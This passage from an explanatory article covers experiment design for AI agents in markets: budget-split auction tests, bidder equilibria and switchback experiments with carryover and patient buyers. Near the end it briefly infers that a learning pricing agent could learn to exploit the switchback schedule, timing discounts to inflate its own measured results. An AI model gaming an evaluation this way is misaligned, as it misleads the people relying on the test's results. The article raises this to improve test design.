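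An agent that plans all the matches in a market needs a different design. Suppose the old plan gives Ann flat 1 and Ben flat 2, and the new plan swaps them. An experiment can't give Ann her new match while Ben keeps his old one, because both would need flat 2. Wang (2026), in *Experimental Design for Matching*, links conflicting matches into chains and loops, then moves along each one, deciding at random whether to make each match while taking into account whether the previous one was made. This gives an unbiased comparison of two fixed plans if the outcome of a match doesn't depend on who else is matched.

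### When the agents react to the experiment

The booking model keeps prices, the number of listings and the arrival of buyers fixed, and the treatment changes only how likely buyers are to book. Johari and colleagues acknowledge that a real change, such as lower prices, could lead buyers and sellers to enter or leave the market. Their main results also describe the market after it has settled down, and settling may take longer than the experiment lasts.

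Sellers may react sooner than that. Masoero and colleagues give the example of treated sellers who get more business and change their marketing, which affects control buyers too. A seller's AI agent could do the same with prices. Suppose the agent raises a treated flat's price for everyone because the flat is filling up. Control buyers then book that flat less often, partly because treated buyers have already taken some of the dates and partly because it costs more. The corrections above would treat the whole drop as competition for stock.

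A seller's agent could learn which arguments work on treated buyers and then use them on control buyers, a problem similar to the one that arises when algorithms share training data. A company can limit this by giving the agent a separate memory for each group and fixing its prices during the test. But the result would then apply to an agent that can't learn from all its customers or change its prices, which may not be the agent the company plans to launch.

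## How can bidding agents be tested when they share auctions and budgets?

A bidding agent spends one budget across thousands of auctions, so two-sided randomisation can't stop its treated and control auctions from affecting each other. Advertising platforms often also divide the budget between the two groups.

### How automated bidding works

When someone searches for a product or opens a social network, the platform auctions the advertising slots on the page. Chen (2025), in *A Practical Guide to Budget Pacing Algorithms in Digital Advertising*, gives the example of a $1,000 LinkedIn campaign seeking clicks from machine learning engineers. Each time a suitable user logs in, the platform predicts how likely that user is to click, combines the prediction with a bid, and ranks the campaign against its rivals. The winner pays its own bid in a first-price auction and the runner-up's bid in a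 second-price auction.

Bidding by hand for every slot would be impractical, so advertisers set a budget or a target return, and software, usually the platform's own, bids for them. The software also has to pace the campaign, slowing its spending so that the budget lasts. One method, throttling, skips some auctions. Another multiplies every bid by the same number, called the pacing multiplier. If a slot is worth $2 to the advertiser and the multiplier is 0.6, the software bids $1.20. It lowers the multiplier when spending runs ahead of plan and raises it when spending falls behind.

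### Two bidders with one budget

Suppose an advertiser has $100 and each sale costs $2 in advertising. In a test, a new bidder handles half the users and the old bidder handles the other half, but both spend from the same $100. The new bidder spends faster, using $80 and leaving $20 for the old one, so the test shows 40 sales against 10. Either bidder alone would have spent the whole $100 and made 50 sales, so switching entirely to the new bidder would not change total sales. If each bidder has its own $50, each makes 25 sales and the test correctly shows no difference.

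Splitting the budget still lets the test show a real improvement. If the new bidder could find sales for $1.25 each, its $50 would buy 40 of them, compared with 25 for the other bidder. The ratio would be the same if each had the full budget, when they would make 80 and 50 sales respectively.

Randomising whole campaigns would avoid sharing a budget between treatment and control, but treated and control campaigns would then meet in the same auctions, as bidders did in eBay's email test. Basse, Soufiani and Lambert studied both problems in *Randomization and The Pernicious Effects of Limited Budgets on Auction Experiments*. In one of their examples, four advertisers in a first-price auction each bid 5 under the old rules and 6 under the new ones, so the true effect on revenue is 1. Suppose a separate coin toss assigns each advertiser to the old or new rules. With probability 15/16, at least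 one advertiser is treated, and a treated advertiser wins and pays 6. Otherwise, a control advertiser wins and pays 5. Treated revenue minus control revenue therefore averages (15 × 6 − 5) / 16, or about 5.3, which is 4.3 too high.

One solution is to randomise whole auctions, so that everyone in an auction has the same version. In simulations with three advertisers, the bias averaged as much as 1.5 times the true effect when auctions mixed the two versions, and was almost zero when they didn't.

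Randomising auctions was not enough when the treatment changed the throttling rules. If both versions shared one quota of auctions per advertiser, the estimated effect was zero whatever the true effect was. Separate quotas removed most of the bias. A test of a new bidder that also changes how money is spent therefore needs both randomised auctions and separate quotas.

### The budget split, step by step

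Liu, Mao and Kang (2020), in *Trustworthy Online Marketplace Experimentation with Budget-split Design*, describe the version they developed at LinkedIn.

1. Divide the users at random into two equal groups.
2. Divide every campaign's budget in the same proportion.
3. Make two copies of each campaign with identical settings, and let each copy buy slots only from its own group of users.
4. Toss a coin to decide which group gets the new version.
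5. Double each group's results to represent the whole market, and compare them.

The platform has to track each copy's spending separately and give each copy its own pacing software. If advertisers top up their budgets during the test, the platform has to split the new money too, as *Causal Inference on Stopped Random Walks in Online Advertising* (2026) specifies for tests of reserve (floor) prices.

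A budget split also makes real effects easier to detect, because it puts half of every campaign in each group. Campaign budgets range from under $100 to over $1 million, according to Chen, so the result of a test that randomises whole campaigns depends heavily on which group gets the biggest ones. Liu and colleagues compared the designs in two live marketplaces, using an effect that the budget split had an 80% chance of detecting. Randomising campaigns had a 5.2% chance of detecting it in one marketplace and a 12% chance in the other. A switchback, which alternates the whole market between versions, had chances of 5.1% and 5.2%, barely above the 5% false positive rate.

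In the same marketplaces, tests that randomised users without splitting budgets typically overestimated effects by one to two times. This overestimate was measured by taking the budget-split results as correct, so it would not include any error the two designs share. Liu and colleagues had not yet seen a test get the sign of an effect wrong, but they think this could happen if a treatment helps campaigns that run out of money and hurts those that don't.

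### What a budget split does not fix

Advertisers still compete with one another inside each half. A company wants this competition if every campaign in the treated half has the new bidder, because that half then resembles a full rollout. The competition is a problem if only some campaigns take part.

For example, *Expert-Guided Diffusion Planner for Auto-Bidding* (2025) reports a live test of an agent that plans its bids with a diffusion model, a kind of AI model better known for generating images. The test split the budgets and traffic of a selected batch of campaigns for a week in February 2025. The new agent won 11.29% more conversions than an earlier diffusion-based bidder. Suppose each half of the market had 1,000 conversions to win, and these campaigns won 100 with the old bidder and 111 with the new one. If the extra 11 would otherwise have gone to campaigns outside the test, the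 gain would disappear once every campaign had the new agent.

Small budgets are also hard to split. A campaign with $10 can buy five clicks at $2 each, but two copies with $5 each can buy only two clicks apiece. Pacing software also has less spending to learn from in each half. Liu and colleagues therefore have to assume that a campaign with half the users and half the budget behaves, on average, like the original. They expect this to hold above some minimum number of users, which is easy to reach on a platform with millions, but a campaign aimed at a few hundred specialists might fall below it.

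Bidders with separate budgets can still affect each other if they learn from a shared log of training data. Oh and colleagues tested their filter for this problem with one advertiser on one service that sells ad slots for publishers. They kept the test small to limit lost revenue, because they had to fix each model's share of the traffic even if another model was earning more.

A budget split also holds budgets constant, but advertisers who get better results may later spend more. In the $100 example, a bidder that found cheaper sales would add nothing to the platform's revenue during the test but might add a good deal over the following year.

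The drawbacks of a budget split, which can include a larger minimum detectable effect, may outweigh the extra protection it gives in some markets. *Choosing Online Experiment Designs under Interference in Ads, Recommendations, and Member-Experience Systems* (2026) found this when it compared several designs in a partly simulated market calibrated to data from the advertising company Criteo. This doesn't necessarily contradict the LinkedIn results, because the value of the split depends on how often campaigns run out of money.

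### Many tests at once

A large platform wants to run many tests at once, but each additional split makes the budgets smaller. Ten tests with two groups each would cut a $100 budget into 20 slices of $5. In *Interference Among First-Price Pacing Equilibria* (2024), Liao, Kroer and colleagues at Columbia University and Meta propose dividing the advertisers into submarkets and running a different budget-split test in each.

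To find the submarkets, they link each pair of advertisers by the number of slots for which both are among the top few bidders. Software then groups the advertisers to minimize the links between groups while keeping each group's traffic similar to the whole market's. These aims can conflict. A group of only car makers might be well isolated, but its results would be of little use for understanding supermarkets. Every submarket has both treated and control users, unlike in a design that assigns whole geographic markets to one version.

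Liao and colleagues compared 99 pairs of live experiments at Meta, each with one submarket test and one ordinary budget split. The two designs showed the same direction of effect (positive, negative or neutral) in 75% of pairs, or 79% after the researchers removed results that failed a quality check.

Liao and colleagues put the best achievable agreement at 81.5% for a treatment with no effect, because even perfect tests sometimes disagree by chance. At 90% confidence, both tests correctly show no effect 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), and both wrongly show an effect in the same direction another 0.5% of the time. They take the gap between 75% and 81.5% as a sign of remaining interference, but with only 99 pairs it could itself be chance. Agreement is also a weak measure of accuracy. If most of the treatments did nothing, the two designs would agree at about this rate even with heavy interference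 between submarkets.

*LACRM* (2026) describes a system that uses a language model to find competing advertisers. Live tests on an e-commerce platform used this information both to guide bidding and to avoid splitting competitors between the treatment and control groups. Advertising revenue rose by 1.73%. Some interference may remain between competitors that the language model missed, including pairs that only the older, rule-based method had found.

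### A model of bidders that have settled

A budget split may include millions of users, but they are not independent observations, because the same advertisers and budgets affect all of them. In *Statistical Inference and A/B Testing for First-Price Pacing Equilibria*, Liao and Kroer (2023) point out that the test has, in effect, only two observations, one market with the new version and one with the old. To calculate a margin of error, they need a model of how each market might have turned out with different users.

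Their model is the first-price pacing equilibrium, in which every advertiser has settled on a pacing multiplier between 0 and 1. It has three conditions:

- The highest bidder wins each slot and pays its bid.
- Nobody spends more than their budget, and every slot with a price above zero sells.
- An advertiser with money left over has a multiplier of 1, so nobody lowers their bids unless their budget forces them to.

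Suppose there are 100 identical slots. A bank values each at $2 and has a budget of $60, while a bakery values each at $1 and has a budget of $100. In equilibrium, the bank's multiplier is 0.5, so both bid $1. The bank buys 60 slots and the bakery buys 40. If the bank bid slightly more, it would win all 100 slots and exceed its budget, but if it bid slightly less, it would win none.

There is always exactly one set of equilibrium multipliers, and it stays the same if the slots and budgets shrink in proportion. With 50 slots and budgets of $30 and $50, the bank buys 30 and the bakery 20, still at $1 each. In this model, a budget split therefore reproduces the market accurately at a smaller scale, apart from chance differences between the users in each half. But the theory behind the LinkedIn design assumed that pacing stays fixed across treatments, as Liao and Kroer (2024) note in *Statistical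 Inference and A/B Testing in Fisher Markets and Paced Auctions*. That assumption is hard to defend when the treatment is a new bidder.

Submarkets are less accurate miniatures, because some slots attract bidders from more than one submarket. Liao and colleagues correct for this by estimating how each multiplier would change if the share of such slots, α, fell slightly, and then extending that change in a straight line to α = 0. When close bids are rare, the corrected multiplier of an advertiser that spends its whole budget is

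β − α × (β² / b) × (G − S)

where β is the observed multiplier and b is the advertiser's budget per available slot. G is the average value the advertiser wins per unshared slot, and S is the average value it wins per shared slot, counting slots it loses as zero.

Suppose α is 10%, β is 0.5, b is $0.50, G is $1.10 and S is $0.10. The advertiser wins an average of $1.00 of value per slot (0.9 × 1.10 + 0.1 × 0.10) and pays half of that, which uses up its budget. The corrected multiplier is 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.5 × 1.00 = 0.45. If the shared slots disappeared and the advertiser kept winning the same unshared ones, its multiplier would be 0.50 / 1.10, or about 0.455. The correction removes most of the error, and the remaining error shrinks faster than α.

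Liao and colleagues tested the correction in simulated markets built from historical bids, with 40 advertisers and two submarkets. It reduced the bias considerably, but the margins of error were unreliable. The 95% confidence intervals for the multipliers contained the target value only 83% to 88% of the time. The target was the corrected value rather than the true one, so these figures don't count any bias left after the correction. For revenue, one method's intervals always contained the target, but their width was 19% to 24% of revenue, far too wide to detect a 1% change. Another method's intervals were about 4% of revenue wide and contained the target 81% to 95% of the time.

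### Why second-price auctions are less predictable

In a second-price auction, a losing bid can set the price that the winner pays. This matters especially when advertisers set a target return instead of a budget. Their software can bid more than a slot is worth as long as its purchases together are worth their total cost. When one bidder raises its bids, rivals pay more for the slots they win, miss their targets and cut their own bids, which changes what others pay.

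Li and Tang (2022), in *Vulnerabilities of Single-Round Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding*, show in simulations that bidders behave differently when everyone has the old version, when everyone has the new version and when the market is mixed. One simulation used real bidding data and randomised users, so each auction had only one version. The treatment gave each bid a small bonus in the ranking. Its true effect on revenue was close to zero, but the test showed a loss of more than 1%. Randomising whole auctions did not prevent the error because each advertiser still used one multiplier for both groups, and it suited neither group.

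They also simulated tests that randomised bidders. Each market had 200 bidders, and half used different settings for the software that adjusts their multipliers.

| Settings compared | True change in revenue | Ordinary test | Test with balanced wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | +1.21% | +13.18% | +0.86% |
| Second pair | −0.67% | +3.12% | −0.64% |
| Third pair | −0.29% | +13.49% | −0.24% |

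The ordinary test got the sign wrong for two of the three pairs. In the third, the new settings looked better on every measure but made the market worse when everyone used them. The revenue errors here are all upward, but the error in the test on users was downward, so a company can't correct its results with a standard reduction.

The last column shows a design Li and Tang propose. Every slot sells no matter which version the bidders use, so the average number of wins per bidder can't change at full rollout. After every 1,000 auctions, the platform calculates what bonus or penalty on treated bids would have given each group its proportionate share of wins, and applies it to the next 1,000. The results were close to the truth, though only in artificial markets with fairly simple bidding software. For tests on users, Li and Tang suggest giving each advertiser a separate bidder in each group,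 which separates the groups' target returns as a budget split separates their budgets.

First-price auctions avoid some of these problems. If advertisers have only target returns, the software doesn't have to adjust bids across auctions, so tests on users have no such bias. Tests on bidders are still biased because the bidders compete for the same slots. In 2021 Google moved its AdSense auctions for content, video and games from second-price to first-price, but left those for search and shopping unchanged.

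### When bidders do not settle

These corrections mostly assume that bidding reaches an equilibrium and that there is only one. Second-price auctions can have several. Suppose one bidder values two slots at $2 and $1, and another values them at $1 and $2. If the first bidder triples its bids to $6 and $3 while the second bids its true values, the first wins both slots and pays $3 for $3 of value, exactly meeting its target. The second can't win either slot without overpaying. There is also an equilibrium in which the second bidder wins both slots.

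The two halves of a split market could therefore settle on opposite outcomes even if both use the same software. This is an inference, but multiple equilibria were common in Li and Tang's small simulated markets. More than half the bidders won over 20% less value in the worst equilibrium than in the best.

Bidders may also never settle. *Complex Dynamics in Autobidding Systems* (2024) proves that two bidders with target returns always reach an equilibrium if they adjust continuously, but that larger markets can cycle indefinitely. *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* (Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) proves that such markets can also be chaotic, so a tiny difference at the start grows exponentially. Software adjusts in steps, and if those steps are large, two bidders and two slots are enough for chaos.

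These proofs show what can happen but not how often it does. Anagnostides and colleagues had to choose the slots, values and reserve prices so that the market imitated a chaotic electronic circuit in order to get chaos without large steps. They also cite work showing that, under closely related bidding rules, a standard measure of welfare stays above half its maximum even if bidding never settles. This result is reassuring about the market as a whole, but it doesn't help measure a 1% improvement.

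The proofs cover software that only scales its bids up or down. An equilibrium model may be less accurate for an AI agent like Kuaishou's, which switches between bidding programs every two minutes and so has more ways to keep changing its bids.

A company can check this directly with an A/A test, which runs the same bidder in both halves of a budget split. If the halves often differ by 2% across several random splits, a 1% gain from a new bidder is weak evidence of an improvement, even if an equilibrium model gives a narrow margin of error. The company would need to test both the old and new bidders this way, because the old one may settle when the new one does not.

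## When does switching a whole market on and off give a reliable answer?

In markets without budgets to split, a platform can instead give everyone the old agent at some times and the new one at others, a design called a switchback. Hu and Wager (2022), in *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing*, trace it to dairy research of the 1930s and 1940s, which alternated individual cows' diets and compared each cow's milk yield across them. Ride-hailing and delivery companies now run the same kind of experiment on whole cities.

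A switchback removes competition between versions because the old and new agents never run at the same time. In the earlier market with 100 buyers and 50 items, each buyer gets 0.5 items on average whether everyone is slow or everyone is fast, so a switchback correctly shows no effect.

But the company has to control the whole market. If its shopping agent serves only 5% of buyers, it can switch only those buyers, so it would be comparing adoption shares of 0.05 and 0. A switchback also can't measure private advantage, because treated and control participants never trade at the same time.

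The main drawback is carryover. Flats booked through the new agent stay occupied after the platform returns to the old one, and drivers remain wherever the last dispatching system sent them.

### How carryover distorts the effect

Suppose a new agent would eventually raise a market's daily sales by 10 if it stayed on permanently. Each day, the increase in sales moves halfway toward 10 if the agent is on and halfway toward 0 if it is off.

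If the platform alternates in two-day blocks, the market settles into a cycle. The outcome starts an "on" block at 2 and moves halfway to 10 each day, reaching 6 and then 8. In the "off" block it falls to 4 and then 2. The "on" days average 7 and the "off" days average 3, so the measured effect is 4 instead of 10.

The platform can discard the first part of each block, which is called a burn-in, or use longer blocks.

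| Block length | Days kept | Average when on | Average when off | Measured effect | Days used out of 48 | Blocks in 48 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | Both | 7 | 3 | 4 | 48 | 24 |
| 2 days | Second only | 8 | 2 | 6 | 24 | 24 |
| 8 days | All | 8.76 | 1.24 | 7.5 | 48 | 6 |
| 8 days | Last four | 9.85 | 0.15 | 9.7 | 24 | 6 |

In the last row, the market starts an "on" block almost at 0. By the fifth day it has closed 31/32 of the gap, and over the last four days it averages 9.85. The measured effect is nearly right, but the platform has discarded half its data. With only three "on" blocks to compare with three "off" blocks, one public holiday could easily distort the result.

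Choosing each block's version at random also helps. With two-day blocks and no burn-in, it raises the average measured effect from 4 to 6.25, because half the blocks follow a block with the same version.

Carryover can also favour one version over the other. Hu and Wager compare a forward-looking dispatching system, which keeps drivers available where it expects demand, with a greedy one that always sends the nearest driver. Just after a switch, the greedy system benefits from the well-placed drivers it inherits, while the forward-looking system inherits badly placed ones, so the switchback understates the forward-looking system's advantage. The same could happen with an AI pricing agent that saves stock for busy days, though that is an inference.

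The effect can change sign over time. Xiong, Chin and Taylor (2024), in *Data-Driven Switchback Experiments*, used past experiments at a ride-sharing platform to estimate how effects changed the longer a treatment stayed on, and 68% of the estimated curves changed sign. Some of these changes may be noise, because the effects were small compared with the variation in the data. But an effect can also reverse for real reasons. For example, a new surge-pricing system may put riders off at first, then attract more drivers, shorten waits and raise bookings. If the effect reverses after three hours, a test with one-hour blocks could lead to the wrong launch decision.

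### When carryover lasts a known time

In *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments*, Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao (2020) work out which switching schedule has the smallest worst-case error when carryover lasts exactly *m* periods. They otherwise assume only that outcomes stay within some limit and don't depend on future assignments.

The solution is to toss a fair coin every *m* periods, where *m* is the number of periods carryover lasts, but to make the first and last blocks 2*m* periods long. With 12 days and two days of carryover, the company tosses the coin on days 1, 5, 7 and 9.

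Suppose the tosses give on, on, off, off. The analysis uses a day only if the same version was also running on the two days before it. Days 3 to 6 count as "on" and days 9 to 12 as "off". Days 7 and 8 don't count because they come too soon after an "on" block. The analysis then divides each usable outcome by the probability that that day and the two before it would all have had the same version as they did, which is 1/4 when the three days span two blocks and 1/2 when they fall within one. This makes the estimate unbiased if *m* is correct.

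The best interval between coin tosses depends on how long the carryover lasts in real time. If it lasts two hours, the company should toss a coin every two hours, whether it records sales by the hour or by the half-hour. Tossing more often would leave fewer long runs of one version, and tossing less often would provide fewer independent comparisons.

Choosing *m* requires knowing the market. Bojinov and colleagues cite evidence that the effects of surge pricing in ride-hailing usually disappear after an hour or two. No comparable figure exists for AI agents that shop or set prices.

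### When carryover fades but never ends

In the example with a full effect of 10, carryover never ends completely. 1/16 of the gap remains after four days, and 1/256 remains after eight. Hu and Wager study markets like this, where the influence of past treatment shrinks by at least a fixed proportion each period, but the market may otherwise change in any way from day to day.

"Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing" proves that without a burn-in, the error of an ordinary switchback cannot be guaranteed to shrink faster than 1/T^(1/3), where T is the number of periods. Without carryover, it would shrink as 1/T^(1/2). Halving the error takes eight times as many periods at the first rate and four times as many at the second.

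The slower rate comes from a compromise over the block length, l. Each switch distorts roughly the same number of periods, so the bias is proportional to 1/l. A test of T periods has T/l blocks, so the random error is proportional to √(l/T). Longer blocks therefore reduce the bias but increase the random error. Making l proportional to T^(1/3) gives the best balance, and both errors then shrink as 1/T^(1/3).

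The bias falls exponentially with the length of the burn-in, so the burn-in needs to grow only with the logarithm of T. The error then shrinks as √(log T / T), nearly as fast as without carryover. But this rate applies only to the effect during the periods the company keeps. If every block starts at 8 am and the company discards the first two hours, it learns nothing about the morning rush. Unless the effect is similar in the discarded periods, a burn-in does not improve on the slower rate for estimating the effect over all periods.

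Hu and Wager's solution uses the fact that a coin toss leaves the version unchanged half the time. When a block has the same version as the one before it, its early periods are usable, so the company keeps them. It gives them about twice the weight to make up for the early periods it discards when the version changes. This estimates the effect over the whole experiment at the faster rate.

One ride-sharing simulation, based on New York taxi trips, used 100 blocks of 4,000 seconds each. Discarding the first 800 seconds of each block as a burn-in cut the bias in estimated profit from 2.64 to 0.56. The 95% confidence intervals then contained the true effect in 92% of simulations, up from 78%. Doubling the burn-in cut the bias to 0.16 but made the overall error slightly larger, because less data remained.

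### Daily rhythms and too few switches

A fixed schedule can also line up with regular cycles in the market. Hu (2026), in *Spectral Design of Random-Duration Switchbacks*, gives the example of a ride-sharing platform that switches versions every hour. Since a day has an even number of hours, the 8–9 am peak always gets the same version, and the platform could mistake the effect of rush hour for a treatment effect.

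Hu instead proposes drawing the length of each block at random, with a low chance of switching while carryover lasts and a much higher chance afterwards. In theory, this reduces the worst-case mean squared error by at least 32% compared with tossing a coin for equal blocks. In experiments that Xiong and colleagues simulated on real ride-sharing data, the best schedule also used random block lengths, on average twice as long as the platform's usual ones, and cut the mean squared error by 33%. Most of the improvement came from balancing the two versions across times of day and days of the week.

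Even a good schedule produces few independent comparisons. In *Powerful Switchback Experiments*, Pankratev (2026) derives a formula for how much more data a test needs when a company such as DoorDash, Pankratev's employer, switches each zone on or off independently at random each hour. In a typical case, zones average 20 orders an hour but vary a lot in size, and 20% of the variation comes from shocks that affect all the orders in a zone or hour, such as rain. The switchback then needs 14 times as much data as an ordinary test for the same precision. If the zones were all the same size, it would need five times as much as the ordinary test. More orders in the same zones and hours help little, because the same shocks affect all of them.

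Some outcomes also appear too slowly for switchbacks to measure well. *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* (2026) argues against using them to measure effects on people such as job posters, whose results arrive over several days.

Using several markets at once provides more comparisons. *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (Missault, Masoero and colleagues, 2025) describes a design that switches many items on different schedules. In every period the same share of items has the treatment, and over the whole test every item has it equally often. For example, with four items and four weeks, two items would have the treatment each week, and each item would have it for two weeks. In simulations and in real e-commerce data, this design gave more precise estimates than tossing a coin for each item and week. It also allows for carryover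 of known length.

The design by Missault and colleagues requires that one item's treatment not affect another's sales. Two similar kettles on opposite schedules would still compete, just as they do in an ordinary test. The design is therefore safer for cities that share few customers than for products in one shop. *Sequentially-Rerandomized Switchback Experiments* (2026) uses each period's results to keep groups of regions balanced in the next. It mainly covers short carryover and leaves spillovers between regions for future work.

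### An exact test for a small number of blocks

Ordinary significance tests rely on approximations that can fail when an experiment has only a few blocks. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (Liu and Zhong, 2026) offers an exact test of whether running the new version throughout would give the same outcomes as running the old one throughout.

1. Before the experiment, choose a carryover length and group neighbouring blocks into sections.
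2. Afterwards, keep only the sections that had one version throughout.
3. Drop the start of each section for the length of the carryover, and compare average outcomes under the two versions.
4. Randomly relabel whole sections as "on" or "off" many times, recalculating the difference each time.
5. The p-value is the proportion of relabellings that give a difference at least as large as the real one.

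The test is valid for any number of sections if the carryover length is right and outcomes don't depend on future assignments. Reaching significance at the 5% level takes at least five retained sections, because four allow only 16 labellings, which makes the smallest possible p-value 1/16, or 6.25%. A two-sided test can need six, because swapping every label gives an equally large difference in the other direction.

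Long carryover can make a very large experiment useless for this test. In one of Liu and Zhong's examples, a platform has 300,000 ride requests in 300 blocks, but carryover lasts for 5,000 requests. Each section must then contain six blocks, and the platform keeps a section only if all six have the same version, which happens one time in 32. It can expect to keep 1.56 of its 50 sections and has a 98% chance of keeping fewer than five.

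Liu and Zhong also provide a test for carryover that lasts longer than the company assumed. It checks whether the version running at the end of one section still affects outcomes late in the next. If the test finds such an effect, the assumed length is too short. The test may miss weak or delayed effects, so finding none doesn't show that the assumed length is long enough.

### Customers who wait for the cheaper price

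These methods assume that outcomes don't depend on future assignments. Bojinov and colleagues consider this assumption safe because the company controls the schedule and a passenger doesn't know the next hour's price. But customers can change their behaviour just from knowing that prices often fall. *Unbiased Platform-Level Causal Estimation for Search Systems* identifies changing customer expectations as a limitation of using switchbacks to test prices.

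In *Switchback Price Experiments with Forward-Looking Demand*, Wu, Johari and colleagues (2024) model a shop that sells one product and never runs out. Each day it charges the full price p with probability 1 − q or a discounted price p − ε with probability q. New customers arrive daily, and each wants one item. A customer who values the item at v and buys it at price x, τ days after arriving, gets a benefit of γ^τ × (v − x), where γ is the customer's patience, between 0 and 1.

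On a discount day there is nothing to wait for. On a full-price day, a customer buys only if v is at least

p + [γ / (1 − γ)] × q × ε

Suppose the full price is £20, the discount is £1, half the days are discounted and γ is 0.8. The formula gives £20 + 4 × 0.5 × £1 = £22. A customer who values the item at £21.50 would gain £1.50 by buying immediately, but waiting is worth £1.67 on average, so they wait. If either price were permanent, nobody would have a reason to wait.

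Suppose 100 customers arrive each day and, as in the earlier retail example, buy a total of 100 − 2x units at price x. A permanent price cut from £20 to £19 then raises daily sales from 60 to 62 but reduces daily revenue by £22.

In the switchback, only 56 of the customers who arrive on a full-price day buy immediately. The six who value the item at between £19 and £22 wait. On discount days, the retailer makes 62 sales to new customers and, on average, six to people who waited. Revenue is £1,120 on full-price days and £1,292 on discount days, so the cut appears to raise revenue by £172. The retailer would wrongly choose to cut the price, even though the switchback has removed competition between products.

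Tracking when customers arrived would reduce the error but not remove it. Among customers who buy on the day they arrive, sales differ by six between the two prices, which is three times the true difference of two. Total sales differ by 12, which is six times the true difference. Wu and colleagues prove that for small discounts and equally patient customers, the first factor is 1 + qγ/(1 − γ) and the second is 1/q + γ/(1 − γ).

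### Why two prices cannot remove the bias

The shop can't divide by the right factor because it doesn't know γ. Wu and colleagues prove that no calculation can recover the true effect of price from two-price data alone. The data depend only on demand at the discounted price and demand at the raised threshold, and different combinations of patience and price sensitivity can produce the same two values.

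Suppose 56 new customers buy on full-price days and 62 on discount days. Customers may be patient, with sales falling by only two for each extra £1, as in the example, or completely impatient, with sales falling by six. If they are impatient, the six who value the item at between £19 and £20 won't pay the full price and return on a discount day. Total sales are then also the same as if customers were patient, at 56 on full-price days and 68 on discount days. But the shop should raise its price if customers are patient and cut it if they are impatient. Neither a longer experiment nor a smaller discount would show which is true.

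Adding a third price solves this, at least in the model. Suppose the shop charges £20 half the time, £19 a quarter of the time and £18 the remaining quarter. Customers who arrive on a £20 day have two lower prices to hope for, those who arrive on a £19 day have one, and those who arrive on an £18 day have none.

| Price | Lowest value at which a new customer buys | Sales to new customers |
|---|---|---|
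| £20 | £23 | 54 |
| £19 | £20 | 60 |
| £18 | £18 | 64 |

Sales differ by six between the top two prices and by four between the bottom two. Without waiting, both differences would be two. When the two discounts are equally likely, waiting adds twice as much to the upper difference as to the lower one. Subtracting the lower difference from the upper one therefore gives the amount that waiting adds to the lower one, 6 − 4 = 2. Subtracting that amount from the lower difference gives the true effect, 4 − 2 = 2.

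The correction depends only on the discount probabilities, which the shop sets, so it works even if some customers are more patient than others. A similar formula works with total sales. Both are exact only in the limit of small discounts and a long experiment.

The corrected estimate, which uses three prices, is noisier than the two-price estimate, so it isn't always more accurate. In simulated sales of Diet Coke with γ at 0.8, its mean squared error was 0.015, against 0.055 for the two-price estimate. With γ at 0.5, the two-price estimate was better, at 0.009 against 0.012. With γ at 0.9, both were poor, and the three-price estimate's typical error was about 0.38, roughly three times the true effect of 0.119.

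The correction also assumes that customers know how likely the discounts are, so it may fail if they misjudge the odds or are still learning the pattern. Customers who never notice the pattern buy as soon as they can afford to, so two prices are enough if the shop can separate new customers from returning ones.

### Agents that track prices and learn

Wu and colleagues modelled customers in general and did not test AI agents, so applying their results to shopping agents is an inference. They note that services such as Keepa already show shoppers a product's Amazon price history. A shopping agent could check that history before every purchase and wait for a lower price without its owner having to keep looking. It would then behave like a very patient customer, the kind who causes the largest bias and for whom the third price works worst.

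Longer blocks reduce the incentive to wait, but very patient buyers may still do so. Suppose a full-price day has only a 5% chance of being followed by a discount. By the same formula, customers with γ = 0.8 wait only if they value the item at less than £20.20, and the measured difference among new customers is 2.4, close to the true 2. If shopping agents raise γ to 0.99, the threshold rises to £24.95 and the measured difference to 11.9.

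A burn-in could remove the rush of delayed purchases when a discount starts, but it would not solve this problem because agents hold back purchases throughout the full-price block. Liu and Zhong's test for anticipation would probably miss it too. The test checks whether outcomes depend on which version comes next, but these agents react to the overall odds of a discount.

Pricing agents create a different problem because they learn, and their rivals may too. Hu and Wager's results exclude markets where the effects of early actions accumulate or persist. With eight-day blocks and a four-day burn-in, the measured effect drops from 9.7 to 1.4 if the market closes 5% of the remaining gap each day instead of half. A pricing agent that takes weeks to adapt to its competitors could therefore look almost useless in a test that switches every few days.

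The agent may also learn to exploit the schedule. A discount on the last day of its block brings forward purchases that customers would have made the next day, under the old agent. This raises the new agent's measured sales and lowers the old agent's. If the company trains the new agent on results from that agent's own blocks, it could learn to do this without anyone intending it. This is also an inference, since none of these studies tested a learning agent in a switchback.

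### Checks a reader can ask for

| Check | What it can show | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Report the effect by time since the last switch | An effect that is still growing at the end of a block has not settled | Each point uses little data, and very slow growth looks flat |
| Use at least two block lengths | Different estimates suggest carryover or waiting | Each length gets fewer blocks, and two short lengths can agree on the wrong answer |
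| Switch at random, unannounced times | Reduces confusion with daily rhythms and makes the next switch harder to predict | Agents can still learn how often switches happen |
| Add a third price to a price test | Estimates how much waiting distorts the result | The estimate is noisier and still poor for very patient buyers |
| Fix the carryover length in advance and report how many sections the exact test kept | Shows whether the test had any chance of finding an effect | Long carryover may leave too few sections |
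| Reset the agent's memory at every switch | A changed estimate suggests that memory carries over | The test then measures an agent without experience |

Two short block lengths can give similar results that are both far from the true effect. In the market that closes 5% of the gap each day, two-day blocks give a measured effect of 0.26 and four-day blocks give 0.29, but the true effect is 10. The longer block should therefore be several times the length of the shorter one, and at least as long as the agent is likely to take to adapt.

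Memory resets remove some carryover but may also remove the behaviour that the company wants to test. *Memory-Induced Supra-Competitive Outcomes Between Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents in Optimal Trade Execution* (2026) uses a similar restriction as a control. Its simulated trading agents choose their schedule of trades in advance and can't react to prices or to each other, so such reactions can't explain any unusual outcome that remains. An agent with memory resets is similarly useful as a comparison with the normal agent.

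A company could instead save each version's memory when it switches that version off and restore the memory when it switches the version back on. The restored memory would have gaps, though, and might be out of date. Neither method can erase what customers and rival firms' agents have learned. If they adapt over months, the company has to leave the new agent on for months, and it needs separate markets with the old agent to distinguish the new agent's effect from seasonal changes.

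## When does assigning whole markets to treatment work?

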